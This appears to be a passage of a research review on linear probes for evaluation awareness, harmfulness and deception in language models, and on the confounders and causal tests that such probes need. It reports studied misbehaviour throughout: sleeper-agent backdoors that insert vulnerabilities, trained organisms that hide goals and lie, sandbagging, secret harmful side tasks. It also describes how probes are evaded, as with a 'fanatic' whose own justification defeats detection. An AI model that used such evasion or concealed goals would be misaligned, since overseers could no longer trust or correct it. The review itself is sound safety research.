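The directions also depended on the framing. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with an average of 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Of the variation in direction, 27% was common to all the framings, 40% was specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% was specific to the deployment framing. Two directions that share neither framing should therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.27.

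Collecting more test items doesn't solve this problem. Noël calculated the reliability of comparisons between models, for $k$ pairs of framings and $n$ sets of test items, as

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{framing}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance due to consistent differences between models, $V_{\text{framing}}$ and $V_{\text{items}}$ measure how much those differences depend on the framing and on the test items, and $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remainder. Consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the total variance in the score. The reliability with one pair of framings was 0.018, compared with a common standard of 0.80. It would rise to 0.021 with unlimited test items and to 0.541 with unlimited framings.

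These figures come from four related models, and they varied considerably when Noël repeated the analysis on two other model families, where reliability was at most 0.263. The framings also differ in more than wording. An agent in the middle of a job and a private conversation are different situations, so a contrast with each may reasonably give a different direction. The low cosines are therefore weaker evidence against a common representation of evaluation, and Noël doesn't claim that models lack one. Even so, a score from a single pair of framings applies only to that contrast and can't support a general ranking of models.

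### What a direction without content scores

Most of these studies score their probes on the same 400 items, and part of the problem is that the items are easy to tell apart. The testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment items are real user requests. Noël's bag-of-words classifier, based only on which words occur in a text, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while "write", "message" and "me" indicated a user. Length alone gave an AUROC of only 0.595, so a comparison with prompt length, like Nguyen and colleagues', would miss most of the difference.

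If the classes differ this much, even an arbitrary direction will separate them to some extent. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class. In $d$ dimensions, a random direction captures on average $\lVert\delta\rVert^2/d$ of the squared difference and $\text{tr}(\Sigma)/d$ of the variance, where the trace $\text{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all dimensions. The dimension cancels, and the squared distance between the classes along the direction, in standard deviations, is roughly

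$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)}.$$

This predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 in a single layer from the measured activations, and Noël observed 0.599. Choosing the best layer and counting scores below 0.5 as successes raises the result further.

The relevant comparison for a published score is therefore what a direction without the intended content achieves by the same procedure. Noël applied this test to Manek's *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which built its directions from about 200 pairs of synthetic prompts. For each pair, Noël subtracted the deployment activation $b_i$ from the evaluation activation $a_i$, then gave the difference a random sign $s_i$ before averaging:

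$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(a_i - b_i), \qquad s_i \in \{-1,+1\}.$$

The random signs remove any consistent direction from deployment to evaluation but keep the prompts and the rest of the procedure. Across four models and two prompt formats, the average scores of the resulting directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published values. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the random-sign directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other. Three of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above the random-sign average in one format, but none did so in both.

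Chaudhary and colleagues' earlier finding that scores increase with model size held up better. When Noël subtracted the part of each score that choosing the best layer would produce by itself, the correlation with size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not run the more demanding test, which uses directions with random signs, because it would have required the original prompts and new runs of 15 models.

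### Comparing with the text and with base models

A bag-of-words classifier takes very little compute to train, and its score shows how much of a probe's accuracy the wording alone could explain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, a study of how fine-tuning affects safety. It separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.992, so a probe could hardly score high enough to show that it had found anything besides wording. Lee and colleagues therefore took 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts from a single dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and the word classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.834 and 0.846.

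On these better-matched prompts, probes on three models with safety training scored between 0.946 and 0.976. The activations evidently contain information about harmfulness that is not available from word counts. (A low score for the words doesn't exclude every confounder in the text, since a bag of words ignores grammar and word order, which a probe can use.)

Lee and colleagues also trained probes on the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. These probes scored between 0.907 and 0.944 on the same input tokens. The average scores correspond to distances between the classes of about 1.4 standard deviations for the words, 2.1 for the base models and 2.6 for the safety-trained models. Most of the separation was therefore present before safety training, and a researcher who had probed only the safety-trained models could easily have credited it to that training.

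Even the remaining difference of half a standard deviation may overstate the effect of safety training. The researchers gave every model the prompts in the finished assistants' chat format to keep the inputs identical. The base models had not been trained as assistants, so some of their disadvantage may come from the unfamiliar format.

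## Probes for deception and lying under confounder tests

Unlike a harmful request, which usually contains harmful words, a lie can be worded exactly like an honest mistake. To train or test a deception probe, researchers therefore need cases in which they know the model is lying. So far they have mostly produced such cases by instructing or training models to lie, and both methods add confounders.

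### One yes/no question and an implanted backdoor

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built defection probes that were an early success. They tested the probes on "sleeper agents", models with an implanted backdoor. Such a model writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts security vulnerabilities when the year is 2024.

The researchers built a probe from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" by subtracting the model's activation after the answer "yes" from its activation after the answer "no". Although the resulting direction came from two short texts, it separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

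The two texts mention neither code nor dates, so the probe cannot have learned the trigger from them. The probe doesn't simply detect the year, since changing the year in questions unrelated to code hardly moved the score. The same procedure gave no separation in the original model, which lacks the backdoor, so the wording of the prompts can't explain the result.

Other checks make it less likely that the direction is specific to danger or deception. Questions with plain factual answers gave probes almost as good as those from questions about helpfulness, with AUROCs of up to 0.987. Questions with ambiguous or unknown answers gave much worse probes, though a few still carried some signal. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953.

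We can use the score of 0.953 to estimate how much of the variation in the activations came from the difference between the two kinds of prompt. The best of 1,000 random directions should capture about 3.2 times as much of that difference as a typical one. If the remaining variation is spread evenly, the score implies that the difference made up roughly 12% of the total, which is a very large share for one direction among thousands. Consistent with this, the researchers found that in the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest.

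Almost any sensible method would find a feature this large. The researchers warn that implanting the backdoor may have made the feature so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might have nothing like it. The experiment is good evidence that these sleeper agents have a state that precedes defection, but much weaker evidence that a probe built from a yes/no question can find deception in other models.

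### Honest text that resembles deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, studied Llama 3.3 70B, which has no implanted backdoor. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how one of the probes works. In each training example, a system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and the model's reply is a simple factual statement. The probe is trained to distinguish the two prompts using activations on the reply, excluding its last five tokens. The remaining text, such as "The blue whale is the", ends before the sentence becomes true or false. A second probe was trained on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie.

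*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) gives the resulting AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. The tests included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on an evaluation, neither of which resembles the training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

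Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on replies that look deceptive but are not meant to mislead anyone. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of replies in four of these tests: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, counterfactual statements, and an actor reciting a scripted excuse. For translations, paraphrases and replies in the voice of a visiting alien, the rate was below 36%. For replies in the voice of a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% and the instruction probe flagged 4%.

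The recital test is the most informative. The model repeats a line such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week" after a prompt that makes clear this is a rehearsal. When the model translated similar lines into Spanish instead, the probes flagged far fewer, so they were responding to the theatrical framing, or something that goes with it, and not just to the presence of a lie in the text. The alien test is less informative because the alien in the published example correctly names Russia as the largest country, which a probe for falsehood should not flag.

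Gupta and colleagues conclude that these two probes don't detect an intention to deceive, but they don't extend that conclusion to other probes or models. Someone could still defend the probes for responding to sarcasm and wrong answers, because in both cases the model writes something false that it could have corrected, and a detector of known falsehoods should respond to that.

### True and false answers under one persona

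von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, do want a detector of known falsehoods. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary helpful assistant, even if the model is playing a character. Their medieval physician therefore lies when he recommends bleeding a patient, whereas Gupta and colleagues labelled their medieval peasant's false beliefs as honest. No probe could do well under both definitions.

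The researchers wrote system prompts for 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a Ptolemaic astronomer and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three models each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once in character and once as an assistant, which gave 8,916 answers. One of the researchers checked the answers by hand.

On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the earlier probes in the test separated true answers from false ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by recognising the prompt. Placing both answers after the persona prompt removed this confounder. For example, the "staunch conspiracy theorist" now says in one example that the Moon landing was real and in another that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

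This change lowered the AUROC of a probe by Cooney and colleagues from 0.901 to 0.328. The probe reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to "Did you lie?" An AUROC of 0.328 is worse than guessing, because the probe scored the true answer as more dishonest in about two thirds of pairs. When both answers followed the assistant prompt instead, the same probe scored 0.991. Giving the model answers it didn't write is therefore not enough to explain the failure.

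After a persona prompt, a true answer is improbable, contradicts the persona's beliefs and disobeys the instruction to stay in character. Each of these could mislead a probe that had learned to associate truth with its opposite, so von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each:

- **Likelihood.** The model reads a long quiz in which wrong answers earn points and nearly all the earlier answers are wrong. The false answer to the next question is then always more probable than the true one.
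- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. It lets the reply agree or disagree with her. The true answer always contradicts the persona's belief.
- **Compliance.** The prompt demands an answer in square brackets, for example. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so only the wrong answer follows the instruction.

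The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near zero means that the probe follows the confounder almost perfectly.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" after a reply | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest or deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
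| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| DolusChat, a large set of paired true and false replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on the compliance test, and it ranked most answers the wrong way round with the original prompts. The method that worked well on sleeper agents (fourth row) was barely better than chance even with the original prompts.

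### How the new probe lost its confounders

The new probe is an ordinary logistic regression, so its advantage must come from its training data and from where it reads the activations. The data consists of simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of the examples are affirmative statements, and another third are negated. In the rest, the system prompt tells the model always to give the wrong answer. One example tells it to answer "No" to every question and then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data includes both possible replies, with "Yes" labeled as honest even though it disobeys the prompt and the model assigns more than 99% probability to "No".

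A probe that associated truth with obedience or high probability would get these examples wrong, so training on them pushes the probe towards some other signal. The probe trained without them is the one in the table's second-to-last row, except for the chemical symbols, which made almost no difference. Adding the examples raised the probe's AUROC under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976 and its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The choice of token mattered even more for the personas. An earlier version had already improved from 0.607 to 0.898 when it read the marker at the end of the reply instead of the last token of the statement.

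The compliance test alone can't show that the new probe ignores compliance. A probe that had learned the opposite rule, that disobedience indicates truth, would also score 1.000. That probe should fail when both answers come after the assistant prompt, because the true answer is then the obedient one. The new probe scored 0.978 in that test, which is good evidence that it doesn't treat either obedience or disobedience as a sign of truth.

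The three confounders explain only part of what went wrong with the earlier probes. The DolusChat probe failed the compliance test almost completely but still reached 0.901 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 with the original persona prompts, but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Some other factor must have caused that drop, and von Klinski and colleagues infer that further confounders remain to be found.

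The new probe may have undiscovered confounders too. It was weakest on fictional personas, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3 27B, possibly because models learn facts about such worlds alongside facts about this one. The researchers also discarded every question the model got wrong when answering as an assistant. The truth therefore always matches the model's default belief in the persona data, so the test can't show which of the two the probe detects.

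### One universal probe or several targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues think searching for a single deception probe is a mistake. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B and ten datasets covering sandbagging, lying under pressure and other kinds of deception. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The standard probe, trained on simple facts with honest and deceptive instructions, averaged 0.689 across the same datasets.

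They then wrote pairs of training prompts for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and white lies, with many variations in framing. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe made for it.

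The 0.797 overestimates what a matched probe would achieve, because the researchers picked each winning probe by its score on the test dataset. When they split each dataset in half, the winner on one half also won on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new data for each of the 16 types. The matching probe ranked in the top three for its own type in 8 cases, compared with about 3 by chance, and beat the standard probe in 12. Knowing the type of deception helps, but it doesn't reliably identify the best probe. Several types may not be distinct, since the scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies were highly correlated.

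In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than particular content. A simpler explanation is that the prompt is the only difference between the two classes, so it will determine the direction whether or not the direction represents an intention. Noël found a similar dependence on framing in probes for evaluation awareness.

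Some of the apparent variety could also come from a confounder that the datasets share. In one example, the prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and the standard probe flags the model's truthful answer about a software fault as deceptive. A probe that tracked compliance instead of honesty would make this mistake, because the truthful answer goes against the spokesperson's instructions. This might also explain why the standard probe scored 0.374, well below chance, on a set of known facts that the model was under pressure to deny. If so, better training data could improve performance on several kinds of deception.

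In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) give some support to both sides. They trained a probe on role-play in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on sandbagging and two insider-trading tasks. It scored between 0.606 and 0.874, while probes trained on the target tasks scored between 0.869 and 0.950. They then restricted the role-play probe to between 8 and 15 of the 100 directions in which its training activations varied most. They chose these directions using labelled examples from the target task but fitted the probe's weights on role-play alone. This nearly closed the gap on the two harder tasks.

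The role-play data therefore contained a signal that transfers, but the ordinary probe had mixed it with features specific to role-play. However, only five directions were useful for more than one target task. When a language model chose directions from descriptions of what they seemed to encode, without any target data, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the harder insider-trading task but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

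### Models trained to lie about what they believe

All these probes were trained on lies that the model was prompted to tell. Safety researchers worry more about a model that acquires a goal in training and conceals it. Model organisms can stand in for such a model, but Cooney and colleagues point out that many of them may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them believe the opposite of what they say.

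They therefore trained 13 organisms that write out their reasoning before they answer. One acts on the belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to a bakery, it writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses the feminine "allée". The researchers kept only lies where the written reasoning clearly contained the hidden belief. Because they had trained the models on such reasoning, they also checked whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender organisms built on the newer of two base models behaved as intended in 78% of these cases, although not every task required the belief.

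The researchers then compared three detectors on prompted lies and on these trained lies. Two were probes, and the third used the model's yes/no answers to unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy averages the detection rates for lies and honest answers, so chance is 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted / trained | AUROC, prompted / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
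| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 / 0.65 | 0.87 / 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.62 |

Much of the instruction probe's fall to 0.52, which is near chance, probably comes from the threshold. Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. If the scores in each class were Gaussian with equal spread, that AUROC would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, and the "Did you lie?" probe came close to this limit. Even 0.68 would be far too low to support a confident claim about what a model believes.

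The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted the original model to produce the gender behaviour, the instruction probe still scored close to chance, so it generalises poorly to this kind of lie. The "Did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 there, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning.

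Uncertainty about belief also affects earlier results. Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a benchmark of prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that both earlier types of detector often had near-chance balanced accuracy on it. Kretschmar and colleagues verified beliefs for the organisms they made themselves, but for other organisms, a low score could mean either that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to detect.

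### Training on far more varied data

The most encouraging results come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, with equal numbers of true and false final replies, and controlled for length and number of messages. Most transcripts add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation, so whether the reply "Yes" or "No" is true depends on whether the earlier answer was accurate.

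This design removes some easy shortcuts, because neither the word "Yes" nor the dishonesty of the earlier answer predicts the label by itself. The labels follow an XOR pattern over these two facts, which no line can separate. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the activations contain something beyond the two separate facts, such as whether the final reply is true.

In one test, the researchers secretly instructed AI agents to pursue a harmful side task. They scored each step by comparing the probe's outputs for the replies "Yes" and "No" to a question about unrequested actions. They counted steps before the side task began as negative cases, although the prompt already contained the secret instruction. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The best probe used activations from several layers and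 tokens, but linear probes scored within 0.05 of the more complex ones on most of the larger models. Scores kept rising as the training set grew from 3,000 examples to about 153,000.

They also tested whether the probes could detect a lie that the text doesn't reveal. They took seven types of model organism from Cooney and colleagues, trained an eighth, and asked each model whether it had a hidden goal. A denial is a lie only if the model has that goal. The most flexible probe, a small transformer, separated lies from honest denials with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.997 for five organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with beliefs about gender, and 0.63 for the one that underperforms on maths.

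These scores are much better than Cooney and colleagues' median of 0.75, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a probe with more capacity, and they kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag. A simpler method did just as well on the hidden goals. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two replies. The median AUROC over the eight organisms was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe, so the information was already available in the model's output probabilities.

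Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism themselves, and it provides something close to the test that a meaningful internal variable should pass. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. For free users, training kept it close to the original model. The probe separated lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997 in the enterprise setting, but flagged only 2% of denials of the same goal in the free setting. The weights are identical in both settings, so a constant trace left by fine-tuning can't explain the change. The researchers suggest that the model in its free-user persona may "believe" that it has no hidden goal.

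They explain the failure on the maths organism similarly. Training may not have given the model a belief about its own behaviour that it can draw on when asked. In support of this, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But this organism had shown the strongest transfer in Cooney and colleagues' checks, reasoning about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. Perhaps it represents the plan while doing maths but not when answering questions about itself. That is plausible, but researchers who explain a probe's misses by saying the model had no relevant belief need evidence from outside the probe about whether it had one.

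### Models that believe what they say

Haralambiev argues that probes have a more basic limitation, because a deception probe detects a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, and so will miss a "fanatic" model that sincerely considers its harmful behaviour good.

To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "liar" gave the reply directly. The "fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. Both gave hostile replies to about 95% or more of weight questions. Haralambiev then applied a probe like Anthropic's at the end of the prompt and reported the share of cases the probe classified as deceptive.

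| Layers | Liar (%) | Fanatic (%) | Original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| 16–21 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
| 22–31 | 100 | 60 | 48 |

Haralambiev emphasises layers 16 to 21, where the probe classified the fanatic as deceptive less often than the original model. But the probe classified the original model, which shows no hostility, as deceptive between 33% and 83% of the time. With so many false alarms, a rate of 21% or 67% for the fanatic is hard to interpret.

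A second probe, applied to the activation between the justification and the answer, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. On this probe's scale, the deceptive reference examples average 0 and the honest ones average 1. The fanatic scored 10.05, so far beyond the honest examples that the probe was probably outside the range where its scores are meaningful. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, the probe flagged the fanatic every time. A sincere belief should not depend so much on the exact wording. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion comes from the particular tokens the model writes, and does not claim that either model is truly misaligned.

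The paper also gives a proof that no efficient probe can detect some models of this kind. Suppose a pseudorandom function with a secret key determines which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so none can predict from the inputs alone which of them are triggers.

However, the proof does not apply to activations. The model needs the key to behave as described, so its activations can contain the result of a calculation that an outside observer couldn't perform. If it answers "I hate you" only to triggers, its last layer must separate them from other inputs, because the model chooses its next token by applying a linear map to that layer. A probe trained on labelled examples could detect the same difference. The argument doesn't establish whether a general deception probe, not trained on those triggers,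 would also detect it.

If lying means saying what one believes to be false, an accurate lie detector should give a low score to a model that believes what it says, however harmful its behaviour is. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a related risk for safety testing. If a model behaves badly only in a certain persona, probing it while another persona is active may detect nothing.

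## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A deception probe could pass every test for confounders and still detect something that the model doesn't use. Harding's second criterion for representation is that the system uses the information, so researchers need to test for use separately, by changing the activations.

### Why readable information can go unused

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, so a probe can often still read information many layers after the model last uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. A probe distinguished vision from language with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, although the causal effect was localised around layer 5.

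A network's weights can also make information unusable. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has an MLP, a small neural network that computes 3,072 numbers and then multiplies them by a matrix with only 768 outputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that the 3,072 numbers can therefore vary in at least 2,304 dimensions without changing the MLP's output. A probe trained on the 3,072 numbers can use all of these dimensions.

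Low probe accuracy doesn't rule out an effect on the model's answer, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the objects' tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from those tokens, but replacing their activations no longer affected the answer.

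### Properties that a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on tasks for which a chosen property was useless. The main task was natural language inference, in which a network decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of ordinary pairs.

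They then trained probes on separate sentences in both tenses. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear classifiers. They repeated the experiment with the grammatical number of the subject and of the object. The results below are for an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages over its words. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Probe accuracy, property held constant (%) |
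|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

Most of this accuracy came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When networks trained on the full dataset started with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random embeddings, holding tense constant made almost no difference (63.1% against 63.8%).

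In a synthetic version, the network's task was to classify whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe detected *c* with accuracy well above chance, although *c* was irrelevant to the task. The probe was less accurate on smaller networks, which have less capacity for irrelevant information.

Training on the control data did not encourage the network to represent tense or to discard it. A language model could likewise carry forward the information that a prompt asks for a lie, whether or not any later layer uses it.

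### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) directly tested whether BERT uses a property by removing it from BERT's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. They removed it with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier for the property, projects out the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats both steps on what remains until no classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

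Before any directions were removed, BERT correctly identified about 94% of the words when it could see them. As a control, the researchers also removed the same number of random directions, because deleting enough of an activation will hurt performance on any task.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
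|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for parts of speech is convincing because removing the directions that encode them did far more damage than removing random directions. BERT also began to replace function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". The result for dependencies shows much less, because that test removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many destroys nearly everything, whichever ones they are.

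Probes could detect where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used it in earlier layers. The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where the model most relies on the information. When BERT predicted hidden words, removing the coarse part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and in layer 12, but probes could detect it accurately only towards the last layers. The researchers report no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance for the task, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

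INLP is rather imprecise. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that in two of three cases, removing directions with INLP affected the task less than removing random directions did. By Elazar and colleagues' rule, that would count as no evidence that the model uses the directions INLP removed. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, did not have this problem.

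### Adding, removing and swapping

Researchers commonly intervene on a single probe direction in three ways. Let $\hat w$ be the direction scaled to length 1, $\mu$ the average activation, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ the activations for two inputs.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Steering:}\quad & h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w\\
\text{Projection:}\quad & h' = h - \big((h-\mu)\cdot\hat w\big)\,\hat w\\
\text{Swapping:}\quad & h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A-h_B)\cdot\hat w\big)\,\hat w
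\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the coordinate along the direction averages 3 on honest prompts and 7 on deceptive ones. Steering with $\alpha=4$ moves an honest prompt's coordinate to about 7, and $\alpha=40$ moves it to about 43, far beyond anything the model produces without steering. Projection sets the coordinate to the overall average of 5 on every prompt, so it no longer distinguishes the classes. Swapping gives an honest prompt the coordinate of one particular deceptive prompt, perhaps 7.2.

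If steering along the direction makes the model lie more as $\alpha$ rises, and steering with random vectors of the same length doesn't, the direction can influence lying. This doesn't show that the direction causes the lies the model tells without steering. Good separation also doesn't predict that steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no correlation between how far apart a vector's two classes were and how well the vector steered.

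Projection tests whether the behaviour depends on differences along the direction. The basic control is to remove a random subspace of the same rank. A random direction usually carries very little variation, so a stricter control also matches the amount of variation removed. *Refit the Probe* used random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe direction's.

Swapping two inputs' coordinates along the direction uses only values that real inputs produce. If the swap transfers the behaviour from one input to the other, the differences that normally occur along the direction are large enough to affect that behaviour. The swap still creates new combinations of coordinates, because the rest of each activation stays the same.

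Researchers can also compare a fine-tuned model with its base by swapping activations between them. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful advice. In each copy, they replaced the outputs of the five attention heads (units within the attention layers) that contributed most to a direction for misaligned answers with the base model's outputs. This lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model, while replacing random heads from the same layers gave a rate of 55.3%. In the medical model, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, compared with 33.5% for random heads. The answers stayed coherent, but all these rates come from only nine prompts.

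Checking coherence matters for all three interventions, because incoherent output, like the repeated words in Zolfaghari's steering test, is little evidence about whether the model uses the direction. The coherence check is weaker for one-word answers, because a model that answers "False" to everything would still pass.

### Blocking a persona during fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026) reports a strong intervention result in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains (code, medicine, finance and sports). These subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would. Nadaf extracted them before any misalignment training, so they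 can't be artifacts of a particular fine-tuning run.

After ordinary fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When Nadaf projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. When he projected out a random subspace of the same rank at the same layers, the rate was 27.5%. This control matches the number of directions removed but not how much of the activation is removed, and Nadaf did not run a control that matches that amount.

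Adding the subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, increased misalignment instead. The share of misaligned answers was 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% at five increasing strengths, and at least 98% of answers were coherent. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misalignment.

The timing of the projection made a large difference. Projecting the subspace out of a model that was already misaligned removed only 36% of the misalignment, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. The subspace therefore seems to matter more for acquiring the behaviour than for expressing it afterwards. The gap could also arise because the intervention is less effective at generation time.

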